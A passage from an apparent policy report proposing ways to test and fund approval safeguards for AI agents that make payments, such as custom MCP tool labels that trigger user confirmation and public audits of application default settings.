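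The first version could be limited. MCP lets developers attach their own fields to a tool, so the two programs could test a label such as `com.example/moves-money` without anyone's permission. Other applications would ignore it, but the developers could measure how often it caused a prompt, how often people refused, and how many legitimate payments it delayed. The maintainers recommend testing new labels this way before proposing them.

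A funder could also pay for a public test of default settings, repeated after each major release of the most popular applications. Yao and colleagues have shown that researchers can check many of these settings from source code. Regular results would let buyers compare applications and give application makers a reason to improve. Experiments on approval prompts are affordable too, since Hossain and colleagues needed only 80 volunteers for their study. A larger version could test whether showing the payee's account number next to the one on earlier invoices helps people catch a forged invoice.

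None of this would let an outsider force the makers of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to adopt an approval rule. A payment company may be an easier partner, because it has its own financial reasons to want proof of approval.
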